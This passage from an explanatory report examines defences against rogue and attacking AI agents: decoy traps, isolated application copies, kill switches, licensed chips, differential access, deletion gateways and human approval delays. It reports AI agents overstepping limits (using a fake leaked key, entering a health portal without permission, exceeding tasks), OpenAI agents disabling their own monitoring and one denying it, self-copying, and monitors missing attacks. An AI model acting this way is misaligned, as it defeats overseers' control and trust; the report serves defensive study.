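Both modes assume that only attackers exploit decoys. The main experiments with Mantis used only attacking agents, so they do not show how often a harmless agent would exploit a decoy. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a legitimate AI agent that had the correct key for its work but found a fake key that looked leaked, used it instead and lost its access. This was a single case involving a very small model, but a company whose own agents visit its servers should not treat contact with a decoy as proof of an attack.

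### How newer attackers fare

Newer models are much harder to trick. Pasquini and colleagues note that agents are getting better at detecting and rejecting planted instructions, and their shibboleth traps do not rely on such instructions. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 fixed traps of various kinds on six models. On average, the traps influenced fewer than a fifth of an agent's steps.

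Traps that adapt to the attacker have had mixed results. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) built a fake web endpoint that gradually encourages an attacking agent and then asks for the API key for its language model. The trap captured a key in 9 of 48 runs, and all 9 used DeepSeek models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 never handed one over. One of the other agents was safe because its designers had kept the key where its hacking tools could not reach it.

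AgentSnare does not need the attacker to obey anything. It invents files and database records as the attacker explores, and keeps them consistent with what the attacker has already seen. In tests pairing four attacking models with 15 web applications, none of the 60 pairs exploited the real application in three attempts each. But the real weakness stayed open throughout, so the defence worked only as long as the attacker kept engaging with the decoy.

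Roh and colleagues remove that dependence by moving the attacker to an isolated copy of the application. Before any attack, an AI reads the application's source code, predicts where attackers will try to get in, and plans fake pages and passwords. A simple program then watches each visitor. If a visitor uses a fake password, opens a fake page or attacks a predicted weak spot, the program sends all the visitor's later requests to that copy.

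They tested this against Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a hacking tool that criminals and spies have used in real attacks. The table compares the results with those of Mantis and AgentTrap.

| Defence | Attacker's model | Attacks that succeeded without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | Under 3% |
| AgentTrap | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 17 of 18 (94%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
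| AgentTrap | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 29 of 30 (97%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Isolated copy | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 (65%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |
| Isolated copy | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running ARTEX | 35 of 58 (60%) | 0 of 51 (0%) |

The isolated copy did best against current attackers, probably because it works even when the attacker's methods succeed. In about half of its runs against this defence, ARTEX successfully attacked the copy instead of the real system. The program usually identified ARTEX within about half a minute, after five or six requests.

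This defence still has to recognise the attacker before the first successful attack, and keep recognising it afterwards. In the experiments, each visitor had its own connection, so an attacker could not avoid recognition by changing its address, as it might on the internet. Roh and colleagues did not test whether blocking the same visitors would have worked as well.

They tested a harmless program that followed links around the site, and the defence never treated it as an attacker in 117 runs. By the rule of three, that would put the error rate below about 2.6% for similar visitors. But the program did not log in, search or upload anything, and those actions are more likely to look like an attack. A customer mistaken for an attacker would be stuck on the copy, and their orders would never reach the shop. That would be a nuisance, but staff could correct it by moving the customer back.

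Traps may add little protection where the defender can fix the weakness itself, though they can still help detect the attacker. Ghifiardi tested a small model in 60 sessions where it could try to steal records using a key leaked by a web page. It succeeded in all 20 sessions where the page leaked the real key and in none of the 20 where the leak had been removed. In the other 20, the page leaked a fake key as a trap. The model again stole nothing, and the trap identified it and cut it off in 19 of those sessions.

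None of these traps pursues a rogue AI. The accounting firm could keep the intruder busy on a fake server, but other copies of it could still attack someone else.

### Taking away what the AI runs on

A rogue AI needs computing power and usually passwords or access keys. Someone who controls these can stop it without hacking anything, but only where they have authority.

| Method | What the AI loses | Who has to cooperate |
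|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Its access to accounts and data | Whoever issued the credentials |
| Suspending a cloud account | Its rented computers | The cloud company |
| OpenAI's planned automatic shutdown | Its ability to keep running at OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product | The credentials it needs for its task | The company whose systems it uses |
| Chips that need a licence | The use of the chip | Chip makers and whoever issues licences |

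Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Currently, an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

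Pausing by default is a good rule, because an unnecessary pause does much less harm than a missed attack. It would have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym tests continue after a warning. But it cannot help if the monitor misses the attack. In a test of Anthropic's monitoring with ten trials, the monitor never caught 20 of the 40 simulated attacks and caught only eight every time. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal without permission on 18 June, according to Mediafax, and OpenAI did not discover this until 11 August.

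Agent Kill Switch, from the Salesforce-owned company MuleSoft, lets an operator stop a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, everything on a company's account. MuleSoft says a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The product would suit the accounting firm if its own scheduling assistant went wrong. It would do much less against an intruder that used its own servers and needed nothing more from the firm.

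OpenAI's shutdown system also works only on models that OpenAI runs. Congress is considering a bill that would let federal officials order AI companies to disable models capable of catastrophic harm, but an order would not stop a copy that had already left the company's computers.

Chips that need a licence could stop a rogue AI even in a data centre whose owner refused to help. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should work only with valid authorisation. If the licences were withheld, the chips would stop. Axios notes that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism into all cutting-edge chips, and that existing versions are not secure enough against determined tampering. Chips sold before the mechanism was added would also keep working, and a small model such as the one that copied itself across four countries might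 not need cutting-edge chips.

These methods don't require anyone to aim a weapon, but somebody still has to identify the right account or chip. Switching off a chip would also stop every other program running on it. Most mistakes with these methods are easier to reverse than a deletion, because the cloud company can restore the account and the chip can receive a new licence. But the system that issues licences would need excellent security, because anyone who took it over could switch off other people's computers, including a defender's.

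### Choosing who holds the capability

Differential access means giving defenders better access to an AI's hacking skills than attackers get. Developers might release a weak model to everyone, offer a stronger one to users whose identity they have checked, and reserve the strongest for a few organisations. To decide who qualifies, they would consider how securely an organisation could use the model and how many people depend on its work.

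OpenAI already does something like this by offering GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted security teams. Help Net Security reports that the model found 81 flaws in Firefox that earlier AI testing had missed, and fixing them protects everyone who uses the browser. With better access, Hugging Face also would not have had to switch models during its investigation.

This approach relies on the chosen organisations being honest and able to protect the model from theft. It does not make the AI better at choosing targets, and a trusted team can still give it the wrong address. The accounting firm might not qualify to hold the model, but a trusted operator could test the firm's network and send it a list of repairs.

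Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls fail once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. ARTEX is evidence for this. Its author released it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October because attackers had been using it since at least late August, but people who already had copies could keep using them. In Roh and colleagues' tests without a defence, ARTEX broke into 20 of the 40 CVE-Bench applications, not far behind the 26 for Opus 4.8.

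So differential access probably gives defenders a head start rather than a lasting advantage. That can still be valuable if they use it to repair flaws. It would be less useful for a hunter AI, whose makers would need to stay ahead of a rogue AI for as long as the fight lasted.

### Limits that the AI cannot change

A firm that wants its defensive AI to delete things can restrict where and when it does so. Suppose every deletion must go through a gateway, a separate program that accepts commands only for the forty infected computers and only until six this evening. The AI might still delete the payroll from one of those forty, but it could not delete anything from the firm's other 360 computers, however badly it misjudged them.

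The gateway keeps *E*, the systems that suffer harm, inside a fixed list of computers, provided that no other systems depend on the listed ones. This guarantee is much weaker than keeping *E* inside *H*, the set of hostile systems, but it is much easier to check, because the gateway only has to compare addresses and needs no test for hostility. The drawback is that the firm cannot pursue the rogue AI onto computers that are not on the list.

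AISI drew a similar lesson from its own incident. It now recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may try to exceed its task, and that they limit in advance how far it could get. AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges and will allow internet access only when somebody has justified it. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block an action, since in several cases only an alert human prevented serious harm.

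The AI must have no way to change these limits. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), some of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one of them later denied it. The accounting firm should therefore run the gateway on a computer that the AI has no password for. The gateway also has to cover every route out of the network, including DNS, which OpenAI's restrictions failed to cover.

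Ghifiardi built a small gateway of this kind on Google Cloud. It cut off any visitor who logged in to a decoy from the real records for 15 minutes. It refused the visitor's next request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, even though the visitor had a valid key. Meanwhile, a legitimate user completed all 100 of its requests. The gateway also rejected forged and replayed alerts, which would make it harder for an intruder to frame a harmless user. However, several computers can share one internet address, so a similar gateway might cut off a whole office because of one visitor.

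An expiry date limits the harm from a mistake. The detector that searched a million systems wrongly flagged about 1,000 of them. If a defensive AI cut each one off for 15 minutes, the owners would lose 250 hours of access in total. If it wiped them instead, some owners would lose their files permanently. Losing access for 15 minutes could still be dangerous for a hospital, so the firm's list should exclude any computer that people cannot safely do without.

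### What human approval costs

Requiring a person to approve each attack could prevent many mistakes, but approval takes time. The table lists some actual response times and how far a rogue AI would spread in each, if it started with one copy in the accounting firm's 400-computer building and doubled every ten minutes.

| Response | Time taken | Infected computers by then |
|---|---|---|
| Ghifiardi's gateway cuts off a visitor | 0.3 seconds | 1 |
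| An OpenAI employee starts reviewing the September case | 18 minutes | 3 or 4 |
| OpenAI's staff reach their limit for ruling out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 8 |
| AISI stops all its test runs after an alert | Up to 1 hour | Up to 64 |
| OpenAI stops the agent in the September case | About 2½ hours | All 400 |

Getting a person's attention was fairly quick in the September case, and most of the delay came afterwards. AISI's hour is also counted from the alert, although its agents had started misbehaving three days earlier, on 25 July. At the rate in this example, a rogue AI would spread throughout the building in under an hour and a half, though it might spread faster or slower.

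The firm can avoid most of this problem by letting the AI isolate computers immediately and asking a person to approve only the deletions. An isolated copy cannot spread, so if the person decides slowly, the firm loses some working time but the intruder does not gain more computers. The AI can save an encrypted backup before each deletion in case the person also makes a mistake.

Approval works much less well for a large search. A person would need 55 hours to review the 1,099 systems that the detector flagged, at three minutes each. Even if the person approved every correct strike and caught 90% of the wrong ones, the AI would still hit about 100 harmless systems along with 99 hostile ones, so about half of its strikes would be wrong.

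Checking the firm's 40 infected computers would take only two hours, and nearly all the requests would be correct. The person should rely on outside information, such as the computer's own logs, rather than on the AI's explanation.
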